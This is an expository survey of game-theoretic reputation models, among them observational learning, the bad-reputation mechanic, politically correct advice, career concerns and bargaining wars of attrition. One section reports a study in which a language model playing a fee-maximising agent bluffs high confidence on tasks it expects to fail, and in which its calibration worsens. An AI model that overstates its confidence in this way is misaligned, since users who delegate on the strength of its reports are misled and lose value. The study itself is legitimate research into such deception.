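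Customers can also remain uncertain because they reason too simply. In a model by Jehiel and Samuelson, customers see the whole record but assume that a normal firm works hard with the same probability in every period. That probability matches the firm's average, but the firm's actual effort varies over time. A patient firm works just hard enough to keep customers buying the expensive product, and they never become sure of its type.

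### When customers copy one another

Short records do not always help the firm. In Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2022), each customer sees the firm's last K actions and what one or more earlier customers bought, including the previous one. If the prior probability of the commitment type is low enough, a patient firm may earn no more than it would by always shirking.

The following equilibrium of the product-choice game shows how. Each customer sees one past action and one past purchase, the prior is at most one in nine, and δ is 0.99.

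| Effort and purchase in the previous period | Chance the customer buys the expensive product | Normal firm's effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, expensive product | 100% | High |
| Low effort, expensive product | 99% | High half the time |
| High effort, cheap product | 1% | High just often enough to leave the customer indifferent |
| Low effort, cheap product | 0% | High half the time |

The first customer buys the cheap product, and each later customer nearly always copies the one before. After the first period, a firm that works hard in every period waits about 99 periods on average before anyone buys the expensive product. What the firm loses while waiting exactly cancels its later gains, so its average payoff is 1, the same as if it always shirked. More patience does not help, because the equilibrium changes with δ, and at δ = 0.999 the average wait grows to about 999 periods.

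Customers are slow to trust a firm that works hard. A normal firm also works hard much of the time, so one instance of high effort is weak evidence of commitment. The previous customer's purchase of the cheap product is evidence against commitment, since a committed firm that wins customers over never loses them again. Customers therefore worry that a normal firm is rebuilding its reputation only to exploit it. A firm that always works hard eventually wins lasting trust, but too late to raise its discounted payoff, which is the reverse of the timing that Cripps and colleagues found.

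Pei suggests that this could help explain why many farmers in Tanzania still suspect that local sellers adulterate their fertiliser. The farmers are poor, live close together and can easily see what their neighbours buy. But Pei has no detailed data on what the farmers know about the sellers, so the example is a plausible application of the model rather than a test of it.

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee would hold again if customers saw the firm's complete record, since the firm could not then hide an old lapse. Hiding other customers' purchases can also restore the guarantee. Pei proves this when customers see one past action and do not know how long the firm has been in business, provided that high effort costs the firm less when customers trust it.

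A third remedy is reliable information about the product on sale now. Suppose an inspector checks 5% of products at random and certifies the good ones. A low-quality product can never get a certificate, so a customer who sees a certificate buys the expensive product regardless of what earlier customers did. Purchases then provide information about the firm's effort at a rate that does not shrink as the firm becomes more patient. If each customer can also see all earlier purchases, a patient firm secures nearly its Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium.

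Warnings about bad products don't have this effect. If the inspector flags only the low-quality products it finds, a product without a flag is 1.05 times as likely under high effort as under low effort, which is too small a difference to stop customers from copying each other. In an earlier draft, Pei (2020) concludes that regulators should certify high quality, and that the certificates must be impossible to forge.

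### When the audience is unsure what the signals mean

Shoppers who see an "eco-friendly" label may not know whether it reflects a strict standard or almost none. In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) study a firm that knows how its conduct affects the signals customers see, when the customers themselves do not know this.

Their basic example has two possible situations. In the first, clean production gets a good report 75% of the time and dirty production 25%, and customers want to buy if clean production is more than two-thirds likely. In the second, clean production gets a good report 80% of the time and dirty production 75%, and customers do better not to buy, whether production is clean or dirty. The commitment type always produces cleanly.

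Suppose the first situation holds and a normal firm imitates the commitment type. It gets good reports 75% of the time, the same rate as a normal firm producing dirtily in the second situation. However many reports customers see, they can't tell whether they face the commitment type in the first situation or a normal firm producing dirtily in the second. If the situations are equally likely and the prior on the commitment type is 1%, the odds between these two explanations stay at 1 to 99 forever. In one equilibrium, customers never buy, and a normal firm always produces dirtily and earns 0, however patient it is. If customers knew they were in the first situation, a patient firm could secure about 1.

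The customers in Deb and Ishii's example consider the true explanation possible, unlike those in Vong's model. Vong notes that when customers do so, uncertainty about signals does no harm by itself. The problem in Deb and Ishii's example is that the same reports can come from good conduct in one situation and bad conduct in another.

Customers need evidence about the signals themselves. Deb and Ishii add a third action that costs the firm 10 and reveals the true situation. Suppose customers think the firm might be a type that takes this action once and then always produces cleanly. A normal firm can copy that type. At δ = 0.99, the initial loss lowers its average payoff by only 0.1, and it can then build a reputation in the usual way.

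If the evidence about the situation is noisy, one demonstration is not enough. Customers may come to believe the right explanation and later drift away from it, and clean production alone might not bring them back. Deb and Ishii therefore consider types that keep returning to demonstrations. With two possible situations, each round starts with two periods of demonstrations, followed by the conduct the type wants to be known for, which lasts one period in the first round, two in the second, and so on. After 100 rounds, demonstrations account for less than 4% of all periods, so a patient firm loses little by copying this pattern.

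If customers give such types some positive probability, a patient firm earns at least close to its Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium, whichever situation is true. This requires that, for any two situations, the firm has some action in the first that produces signals no behavior in the second could reproduce. Types that always behave the same way, or that stop demonstrating after an early phase, are not enough in general. In some games, a firm may prefer to keep customers from learning which situation they are in, because it can then earn more than its Stackelberg payoff.

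## When does concern for reputation make behaviour worse?

In the product-choice game, a firm that wants good reviews has to work harder, which is what its customers want. Concern for reputation does harm when the action that looks good differs from the one that helps the customer. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which this difference destroys a whole market.

### The honest mechanic

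Each period, a new motorist decides whether to hire the same mechanic. The car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of u and the wrong one gives −w, where w is greater than u. In this example, u is 1 and w is 2. A motorist who does not hire the mechanic gets 0. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which ones the cars needed.

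A normal mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so he has no reason to cheat on any single job. The bad type is a commitment type that replaces every engine. Here μ is the probability that the mechanic is bad, so a normal mechanic wants μ to be low.

| Mechanic's policy | Motorist's average payoff | Chance of an engine replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Make the right repair | 1 | 50% |
| Replace every engine | −0.5 | 100% |
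| Tune up every car | −0.5 | 0% |

If motorists knew the mechanic was normal, there would be an equilibrium in which they all hired the mechanic and got the right repair. Suppose instead that μ, the probability they assign to the commitment type, starts at 1%, and that they expect a normal mechanic to make the right repair. A tune-up then proves that the mechanic is normal, while an engine replacement doubles the odds of the commitment type. Motorists hire as long as μ is below two thirds. After seven engine replacements in a row, μ is 56% and the next motorist still hires. After eight, it is 72%, so nobody hires the mechanic again.

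Now consider a normal mechanic who has replaced seven engines, all of which needed replacing, and finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it earns 1 and ends the business. A tune-up costs 2 but proves that the mechanic is normal, which brings in every later motorist. The tune-up is better if

−2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or equivalently δ > 3/4.

For other payoffs, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, gives the cutoff as (u + w)/(2u + w).

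A mechanic with δ above 3/4 would therefore tune up the eighth car whatever it needed. The eighth motorist foresees this, expects a payoff of −0.5 from either type, and stays away. Seven engine replacements are then enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same choice with the seventh car, and the seventh motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though the mechanic is 99% likely to want to do the right repair.

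A smaller initial doubt doesn't help. If μ starts at one in a million, it takes 21 engine replacements in a row to drive motorists away, and the same argument then works back from the 21st. Making the mechanic less patient helps, contrary to most earlier results. At δ = 0.7, the mechanic would replace the eighth engine, so motorists can safely hire. A normal mechanic then loses the business only if the first eight cars all need new engines, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

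These calculations assume that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be normal. Without that assumption, there can be equilibria with some hiring, but Ely and Välimäki prove that the normal mechanic's payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1. If proving he was normal brought in much more business, a patient mechanic would perform needless tune-ups to prove it. Motorists must therefore hire rarely on average, even when they know the mechanic is normal.

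### What the collapse requires

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, looked for the features that make this happen in other games. Their theorem says that a patient player earns little more than it would with no customers at all if the following conditions hold:

- Customers can stay away, and later customers then learn nothing about the player's conduct.
- Customers take part only if they think a helpful action is likely enough.
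- Helpful actions sometimes produce a bad signal, such as an engine replacement, which is more likely still from a harmful commitment type.
- The player has another action that makes the bad signal less likely but drives customers away if they expect it, such as tuning up every car.
- Having no customers is the worst outcome the others can impose on the player.
- Commitment types that act helpfully are rare enough compared with harmful ones.

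Many kinds of expert advice could fit this description, including advice from doctors and stockbrokers, but ordinary effort usually doesn't. Suppose the player chooses the level of some activity, and there are only two signals, high and low, with more activity making the high signal more likely. Ely and colleagues show that this game meets their conditions on actions and signals only if customers would stay away both when the level is lowest and when it is highest. In the product-choice game customers like the highest level of effort, so the firm cannot drive them away by trying too hard to avoid a bad review.

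The theorem still applies even when later motorists can see whether each repaired car ran properly, if the diagnosis is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time. The commitment type then successfully replaces the engine on 50% of jobs and an honest mechanic on 47.5%, so each successful replacement multiplies the odds that the mechanic is the commitment type by 1.05. Suspicion builds much more slowly than when motorists can't see whether the repair worked, but a sufficiently patient mechanic still wants to avoid it.

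The most obvious way to prevent the collapse is to add a commitment type that always makes the right repair. If motorists think this type is more than one third likely, they hire the mechanic no matter how they expect a normal mechanic to behave. A normal mechanic can then do one needless tune-up to rule out the bad type and still be hired, so a patient one earns close to 1 on average. But a small chance of the honest type does little to help, because a normal mechanic who has replaced several engines in a row still wants to prove that they are not the bad type. Wolitzky points out that when both commitment types are very unlikely, the honest type must be vastly more likely than the bad one to prevent the collapse.

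A normal mechanic can also reveal his type by offering a visible discount. If the mechanic can give each motorist a discount worth more than 0.5, motorists would hire even a mechanic who tunes up every car. There is then an equilibrium in which a normal mechanic offers the discount once, the bad type doesn't, and motorists hire the normal one from then on. A discount too small to attract motorists by itself has no effect.

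The theorem also does not apply if customers can see the mechanic's whole policy, including what the mechanic would have done with a car that needed the other repair. It can fail too if customers have a punishment worse than staying away and needless tune-ups sometimes leave evidence that honest repairs never do. Customers can then threaten to use that punishment against needless tune-ups.

Part of the problem is that each motorist cares about only one repair. Hiring the mechanic would give later motorists information, but the first motorist would bear the loss. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided in models where everyone has long-run objectives.

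Forgetting old repairs is less reliable. Sperisen (2018) shows in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* that motorists still stay away if they see a long but limited stretch of past periods. A bad signal deters the motorists who see it, and their absence leads later motorists to stay away too. Very short records avoid the collapse only because motorists learn too little from them to change their decisions. The result is better if motorists see a random sample of past periods in which older ones are less likely to appear.

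### Advice that looks biased

A stockbroker who thinks a share is a good buy may hesitate to recommend it if clients suspect that brokers want to get rid of surplus stock. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that even an adviser who cares only about helping the client may withhold true advice for this reason.

In each of two periods, the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser gets a private signal that is right, say, 75% of the time. The adviser reports 0 or 1 to the client, who then chooses an action and afterwards sees the true state. The client wants the action to be as close to the state as possible. An unbiased adviser wants the same thing, while a biased one always wants a higher action.

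Suppose the client thinks the two types are equally likely. Suppose also that an unbiased adviser reports the signal truthfully and a biased one always reports 1. After the first period, the client's belief is as follows.

| Report | True state | Chance that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | Either | 100% |

A report of 1 lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because a biased adviser is more likely than an unbiased one to make it. Morris proves that this happens in every equilibrium where the first report influences the client. A report of 0 improves the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be wrong.

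An unbiased adviser whose signal is 1 therefore has a reason to report 0. The client makes a worse decision now but takes the adviser more seriously next time. If losses are the square of the gap between the action and the state, reporting 0 is worthwhile in the example when the second decision is more than about 12 times as important as the first, and in that case honest advice cannot be an equilibrium.

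The more often unbiased advisers report 0 when their signal is 1, the less weight clients give to a 0. A false 0 then does less damage to the current decision, so advisers have less reason to avoid lying. When the second decision is important enough, this feedback continues until no first-period report conveys any information. In Spence's model, schooling costs workers the same whatever employers believe about it, so this feedback does not arise.

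In Morris's example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If the scientist said so, a policy maker would be more likely to think the scientist is racist and to discount later advice on other subjects. The scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action, and because the policy maker knows this, the policy maker learns nothing from the recommendation.

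In this model, concern for reputation can also make a biased adviser give less biased advice, and the first report may help the client tell the types apart. These benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice. Advice is certain to become worthless only when the current decision matters much less than the later one.

The result depends on clients knowing the direction of the possible bias. Sobel's enemy adviser wanted the client to be wrong, so a true report never looked suspicious. Honest advice is also possible if the adviser's information is perfect, because clients can then treat any wrong report as proof of bias. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, describe circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position, rather than the safe one, to improve their reputations.

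### Looking able

Advisers may also want to look skilled. Wolitzky describes an argument by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein about financial advisers whose pay depends on how skilled the market thinks they are. Suppose asset A is the better buy 90% of the time. A skilled adviser always knows which asset is better, and a less skilled one gets a signal that is right 60% of the time. If both reported honestly, the skilled adviser would recommend B 10% of the time and the less skilled one 42% of the time. Recommending B would therefore make an adviser look less skilled, so an adviser whose signal favours B would be tempted to recommend A.

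Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied how concern for reputation affects effort. A manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and the manager doesn't know their own ability either. Employers pay each year's expected output in advance, with no bonuses, so the manager's only reason to work is that higher output today makes them look more able and raises their later wages.

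Suppose the market's initial information about ability is as precise as one year's output would be. An extra unit of output then raises the wage in year s by 1/s. If effort a costs the manager a²/2, effort in year t is

δ/(t + 1) + δ²/(t + 2) + δ³/(t + 3) + …

The efficient level of effort is 1, since a unit of effort adds a unit of output. At δ = 0.9, effort changes over a career as follows.

| Year | Effort |
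|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

The manager works too hard at first and too little later. As employers become more certain about the manager's ability, another year's output changes their estimate less, and effort falls towards zero. Employers expect the early effort and allow for it, so it does not mislead them. But a manager who worked less than they expected would look less able, so Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the original paper and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

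Effort can last if ability keeps changing, for much the same reason that a restaurant's reputation can last if its owner may change. If ability shifts randomly each year and the variance of these shifts is a tenth of the variance of luck, effort settles at 0.71 when δ = 0.9. It gets closer to 1 if the manager is more patient, ability changes more, or output measures ability more accurately.

In this model, an action that makes the manager look more able also produces something useful. Holmstrom notes that this is not always the case, since schooling that is purely a signal makes a person look more able without producing anything useful.

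### When a good record is bad news

A rival deciding whether to enter a market may care about both the incumbent's future behaviour and market conditions that only the incumbent knows, whereas the mechanic's customers cared only about the repair. In Pei's *Reputation Effects Under Interdependent Values*, a record of fighting entrants can suggest that conditions are good for the rival.

Pei's example is a chain-store game in which the incumbent knows whether customers' price sensitivity is high or low. Each cell lists the incumbent's payoff first, and f is the extra cost of fighting when sensitivity is low.

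| Price sensitivity and incumbent's action | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| High, fights | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| High, shares | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Low, fights | 2 − f, 0 | −f, 1 |
| Low, shares | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

If everyone knew that sensitivity was high, Fudenberg and Levine's theorem would guarantee a patient incumbent a payoff of about 2. But when sensitivity is low, a rival gains 1 by entering even if the incumbent fights. So a rival that is certain of a fight will still enter if it thinks sensitivity is more likely to be low than high.

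Suppose there is a 1% chance that the incumbent is committed to fighting and sensitivity is high, and a 30% chance that the incumbent is normal and sensitivity is low. Rivals might believe that a normal incumbent always fights when sensitivity is low and never does when it is high. They would then expect fighting in both cases, so even after many fights the odds would still be 30 to 1 that sensitivity is low, and rivals would keep entering.

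The payoff guarantee returns if the misleading normal types are rare enough compared with the commitment type. In this example, their probability would have to fall from 30% to below 1%. Pei proves that a limit of this kind is sufficient whatever the long-run player's payoffs are, and almost necessary for a guarantee that covers all such payoffs. This condition is demanding because reputation models usually assume that commitment types are rare.

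Under a different condition on payoffs, commitment types can be arbitrarily rare. In the example, the condition is that f is positive, which means that fighting reduces the incumbent's payoff less when sensitivity is high. The incumbent is then more willing to fight in the state that would keep rivals out, as with single-crossing in signalling games. If rivals initially think high sensitivity is more than 50% likely, a patient incumbent secures a payoff of about 2 when sensitivity is high and about the larger of 2 − f and 1 when it is low.

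If rivals start out more pessimistic and commitment types are rare enough, behaviour is the same in every equilibrium. When sensitivity is high, a normal incumbent always fights. When it is low, the incumbent decides at random at the start whether to always fight or never fight. For example, if there is a 30% chance that sensitivity is high, an incumbent facing low sensitivity chooses to always fight with probability close to 3/7. A fight then raises the rivals' belief in high sensitivity to about 50%, which leaves them indifferent between entering and staying out.

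The incumbent keeps its reputation in all these equilibria. If it stopped fighting, rivals would become more confident that sensitivity is low, and no equilibrium from then on would give it a high payoff. In Li and Pei's analysis of ordinary reputation games, by contrast, a patient firm could abandon its reputation and still do well.

### When a dishonest failure looks like bad luck

Motorists abandon the mechanic because honest repairs can look dishonest. The opposite mistake is to take a dishonest agent for an honest one. If an agent's failures look like an honest agent's bad luck, it can exaggerate more safely, so reputation restrains it less. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this problem in *The Confidence Game*, where an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task.

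The game has two rounds. In each round, a user can complete a task alone for a net payoff of 0.5 or pay the agent 0.1 to attempt it. Success is worth 1. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind it faces. The agent reports either high or low confidence. The user gains by delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%, so a fully informed user would delegate easy tasks and do hard ones alone.

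The agent's type has two parts, honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one maximises its fees, which it collects whether or not it succeeds. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user believes the agent is honest with probability μ and sees how it performed only after delegating.

If users believed that even strategic agents reported honestly, they would always take high confidence to mean an easy task and attribute any failure to the 15% chance of bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, and lose no trust when it failed. Honest reporting by strategic agents is therefore not an equilibrium in either round.

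How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end that trust, a bluff earns one fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then bluffs every time only if

1 > 0.85δ, or equivalently δ < 1.18.

Here δ can exceed 1 because the second round stands for the whole rest of the relationship. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, usually at a rate that leaves the user indifferent between forgiving a failure and not. Increasing the agent's patience further changes how often the user forgives, but does not make the agent bluff less.

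In theory, an agent may also claim low confidence on an easy task. This can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, play the agent. They told it the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability, the relative importance of the two rounds, and its true chance of success. They also told it that it was able and strategic and should maximise its total fees. They ran 20 trials for each combination of 25 sets of beliefs, four values of δ and two kinds of task. Of the 4,000 trials, 3,999 produced a valid report.

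The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. In 16 of the 25 combinations, the user would trust a report of high confidence even if every strategic agent bluffed. The next table compares the model's bluffing on hard tasks in these cases with the equilibrium rates.

| δ | Trust survives a failure: model | Equilibrium | One failure ends trust: model | Equilibrium (average) |
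|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.54 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The model bluffed too little where its reputation was safe. It also bluffed more at the lowest δ in both cases, although in equilibrium only an agent that could lose the user's trust through one failure would do so. The fourth and fifth columns match closely at higher δ partly because averaging hides the differences between individual combinations. The equilibrium rates for these combinations range from 14% to 93%, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%.

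To explain the model's departures, Arghal and colleagues had it state the payoffs it expected from each report before choosing one. When the totals differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time, so the departures came mainly from its expectations. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's figures implied, on average, only a 68% chance of delegation. When its reputation would survive any failure, it expected to collect only 44% of the next fee, so it acted as if its reputation were more fragile than it was.

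The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model bluffed. Across five versions that explained what a strategic agent could do, the bluffing rate on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results come from the version with the least bluffing. Every version assigned the model a strategic role, so the experiment measures how it plays that role. I would not use the 56% to estimate how often a model exaggerates when nobody has told it to maximise fees.

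Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who believes every report would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knows how the agent reports would still suffer about 71% of that loss, because a high report no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones well enough. If every agent were strategic, the trusting user would do worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were able. These figures assume that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which the experiment did not measure.

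In a second experiment, the model estimated its chance of success on 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, first outside the game and then as the agent in the game. Its average confidence rose from 82% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its answers were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

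## What happens when both sides have a reputation to protect?

In most of the games so far, only one side had a reputation to build. The chain store's rivals didn't know whether the store was tough, but the store knew what each rival stood to gain or lose. If the store faces the same rival repeatedly, the rival may want to look tough too, because a store that expects the rival to enter whatever happens has nothing to gain from a price war. Kreps and Wilson analysed this contest in the same paper as their one-sided model.

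### A price war between two possible bluffers

A weak rival has the usual payoffs, gaining b when the incumbent shares the market and losing 1 − b when the incumbent fights. There is now a small chance that the rival is tough. A tough rival always enters because it profits even when the incumbent fights. Each firm knows only its own type.

If both firms act tough, the price war continues until a weak one gives in. A rival that stays out once shows that it is weak. The game is then the same as in the one-sided model, and the rival stays out until almost the end. As before, an incumbent that shares the market once shares it from then on.

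The exact solution with separate rounds is tedious, so Kreps and Wilson also let time run continuously. Suppose time *t* remains. A weak incumbent loses 1 per unit of time while the war lasts, and would earn *a* × *t* over the rest of the game if the rival gave in now. A weak rival loses 1 − *b* per unit of time while the war lasts, and would earn *b* × *t* if the incumbent gave in now.

Neither firm can plan to give in at a predictable moment. The other would hold out until then, so the first firm would do better to give in immediately and avoid the losses in between. Each weak firm must therefore give in at random, at a rate that leaves the other just willing to continue. The incumbent loses h by fighting for a short time h, so the chance that the rival gives in during that time must be h/(at) to make up for the loss. The rival's rate is therefore 1/(at), and the same calculation from the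 rival's side gives the incumbent a rate of (1 − b)/(bt). If either rate were higher, the other firm would want to hold out, and if it were lower, the other firm would want to give in at once.

Each rate is an average over the firm's two possible types, weighted by the opponent's beliefs. Only weak firms give in, so each firm's reputation rises while the war goes on. By Bayes' rule, its growth rate equals the rate at which the opponent expects the firm to give in.

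Both reputations have to reach 100% at the same moment. If the incumbent's reputation got there first, a weak rival would know it could not win and would give in immediately. A weak incumbent would foresee this and keep fighting just beforehand, so it would not be giving in at the required rate. Reputations that start at arbitrary levels usually would not reach 100% together, so the firm whose reputation would get there later gives in at the very start with some probability. If it does not give in, its reputation jumps, which makes up the difference.

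The table shows the results for Selten's payoffs (a = 1.5 and b = 1/2) and an incumbent with a reputation of 10%. The payoffs are averages per unit of time.

| Rival's reputation | Who may give in at the start | Probability | Weak incumbent's payoff | Weak rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rival | 100% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Rival | 77% | 1.15 | 0 |
| 21.5% | Neither | – | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Incumbent | 39% | 0 | 0.20 |

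Once the war is under way, a weak firm expects a payoff of 0, because it is willing to give in at any moment and giving in is worth 0. In the second row, a war that starts can last for up to 90% of the available time if either firm is weak. If both firms are tough, it never stops. A 10% reputation, which kept out nearly every rival in the one-sided game, is worth nothing to a weak incumbent whose rival has a reputation of 21.5% or more.

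Such wars occur only if both sides expect to play again. Kreps and Wilson also consider a series of rivals who share the same unknown type but play only once each. The first rival then has little reason to bluff, so it nearly always stays out if it is weak. A weak incumbent still fights the first few entrants fairly often, to discourage weak rivals from entering.

### Bargaining by holding out

Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Without stubborn types, who never give in, it has many equilibria, because either side could be the one that gives in at the start, with any probability. There is only one equilibrium when stubborn types are possible. Abreu and Gul used this result in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) to explain how two people divide a surplus worth 1.

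In the simplest version, each player i may be a commitment type that always demands a share αᵢ and rejects anything less. The two demands add up to more than 1. A normal player can hold out for the same share as its commitment type or concede by accepting the other player's demand. Player i discounts the future at rate rᵢ, so a payoff of 1 at time t is worth e^(−rᵢt) today.

Consider a normal player 2 who could concede now and receive 1 − α₁. Waiting costs it r₂(1 − α₁) per unit of time. If player 1 concedes first, player 2 receives α₂ instead, which is better by α₁ + α₂ − 1. To keep player 2 indifferent, player 1 must concede at the rate

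λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

and player 2 must likewise concede at the rate

λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

These rates are constant, so player i's reputation μᵢ grows exponentially and reaches 1 after a time

Tᵢ = −ln μᵢ / λᵢ.

The player with the longer time is the weaker one and must concede with positive probability at the start.

Suppose each player demands 0.6, both discount rates are 0.1, and the reputations are 10% for player 1 and 1% for player 2. Both concession rates are then 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. Without an immediate concession, player 1's reputation would reach 100% after about 11.5 units of time and player 2's after about 23. Player 2 therefore concedes at once with probability 0.9. If it does not, its reputation rises to 0.01/0.1 = 10%, matching player 1's. A normal player 1 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a normal player 2 expects only 0.4.

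Impatience weakens a bargainer indirectly. If r₁ doubles to 0.2, player 2 has to concede twice as fast to keep player 1 willing to wait. Player 2's reputation then grows twice as fast and reaches 100% at time 11.5, just as player 1's does, so player 2 no longer concedes at the start. Player 1's expected payoff falls to 0.4.

A greedier demand also has a disadvantage. The next table varies player 1's demand and keeps the reputations and the other numbers at their original values.

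| Player 1's demand | T₁ | T₂ | Chance that player 2 concedes at once | Normal player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 90% | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 23.0 | 34.5 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 0% | 0.40 |

When player 1 demands more, player 2 has less to lose from delay and more to gain from winning. Player 1 must then concede more slowly, so its reputation takes longer to build. Abreu and Gul's full model has several commitment types, and each normal player chooses which one to imitate. The more often normal players imitate a given demand, the weaker it is as evidence of commitment. Abreu and Gul prove that this model too has only one equilibrium outcome.

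Delay can waste a substantial part of the surplus. If both players demand 0.6 and each has a 10% chance of being committed to that demand, neither concedes at the start. Each normal player expects 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so a fifth of the surplus is lost to delay. The players never agree only if both are committed, which has a probability of 1%.

This waste usually disappears as the chances of commitment become very small, if they shrink in proportion. Both reputations then take a long time to build, so the difference between the concession rates matters much more than the difference between the starting reputations. Suppose r₁ is 0.1 and r₂ is 0.2, and player 1 demands two thirds while player 2 demands a half. Player 1's concession rate is then 0.4 and player 2's is 0.3. Player 2 concedes at once with probability 68% if both reputations start at 1%, and with probability 97% if both start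 at one in a million.

Player 1 would have the higher rate against any demand by player 2 above one third, so it can secure about two thirds of the surplus. By the same reasoning, player 2 can secure about one third. Abreu and Gul show that, with a wide enough range of possible demands, player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and the players agree almost immediately.

The order and timing of offers also matter little, as long as both players can make offers often. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard bargaining model, by contrast, the division depends on how long each side has to wait between offers. The difference arises because a player who offers a compromise reveals that it is normal. If its opponent may still be committed, the opponent does best to keep insisting on its full demand, and the player who revealed itself soon accepts. This argument requires commitment types that never accept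 less than their demand. If player 1's commitment type would secretly accept 80% of its demand, player 2 might offer that, and the order of offers could matter again.

### One reputation in two disputes

A government may negotiate with several creditor groups at once, and a firm may negotiate with several unions. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study a central player, C, who bargains with A and B at the same time. Everyone sees every concession, and C is either committed in both disputes or normal in both. If C concedes to A while both disputes are open, B learns that C is normal, and C then concedes to B immediately.

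Suppose each dispute is over a surplus of 1, everyone demands 0.6 and the discount rate is 0.1. The usual concession rate is then 0.2 again. A has a reputation of 16%, C of 2% and B of 1%. If the disputes were separate, C would concede to A at once with probability 87.5%, and B would concede to C at once with probability 50%.

When the disputes are linked, A waits at first. If B settles, C will face a stronger opponent alone and will probably concede to A at once, so A gains by letting B and C resolve their dispute first. C now loses more by waiting, 0.08 per unit of time, because waiting delays two settlements worth 0.4 each. Only B might concede, which would give C an extra 0.2, so B must concede at a rate of 0.4, twice the usual rate, to keep C willing to wait.

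B's reputation therefore grows twice as fast as C's. In equilibrium, both must reach A's reputation of 16% at the same moment, after which all three concede at the usual rate. B gets there in 6.9 units of time, but C would take 10.4, so C concedes to both opponents at the start with probability 50%. If it does not concede, its reputation rises to 4%.

| Normal player | Reputation | Payoff if disputes are separate | Payoff if disputes are linked |
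|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 0.575 | 0.537 |
| C (both disputes) | 2% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 1% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

B has the worst reputation and is the only one to gain. It gains more when C has more at stake in its dispute with A. If that dispute were worth three times as much, C would concede at the start with probability 75%, and B's payoff would rise to 0.55.

These effects arise only if A or B has the best reputation of the three. If C's reputation is at least as good as both of theirs, the payoffs are the same as in separate disputes. If C's is the worst and A's is the best, C's total payoff does not change, but A still loses and B still gains. In the example, C still loses 0.1 even if all three reputations shrink towards zero in the same proportions, so the loss does not depend on large doubts.

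Hiding the details of a settlement can make things worse for C. If B can see that A and C have settled but not who conceded, B has to allow for the possibility that C did, so C's reputation falls even if A conceded. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that C may then have to concede at the start even when all three reputations are equal. They suggest that their model could explain why small creditors who hold out can get unusually good terms from a government, but they do not test this.

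### When the audience also thinks ahead

A concession in these bargaining games ends the dispute. In many relationships, the two sides keep dealing with each other after one gives way, and each has to consider how the other will react. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee relied on short-run customers. A long-lived customer also cares about later periods, so it might respond differently even if it is sure of what the firm will do today.

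*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) gives an example that shows why. A builder, the player who wants a reputation, works or shirks in each period, and a partner joins in or stays away. The builder's payoff is listed first, and the labels are only for illustration.

| | Partner joins | Partner stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Builder works | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
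| Builder shirks | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |

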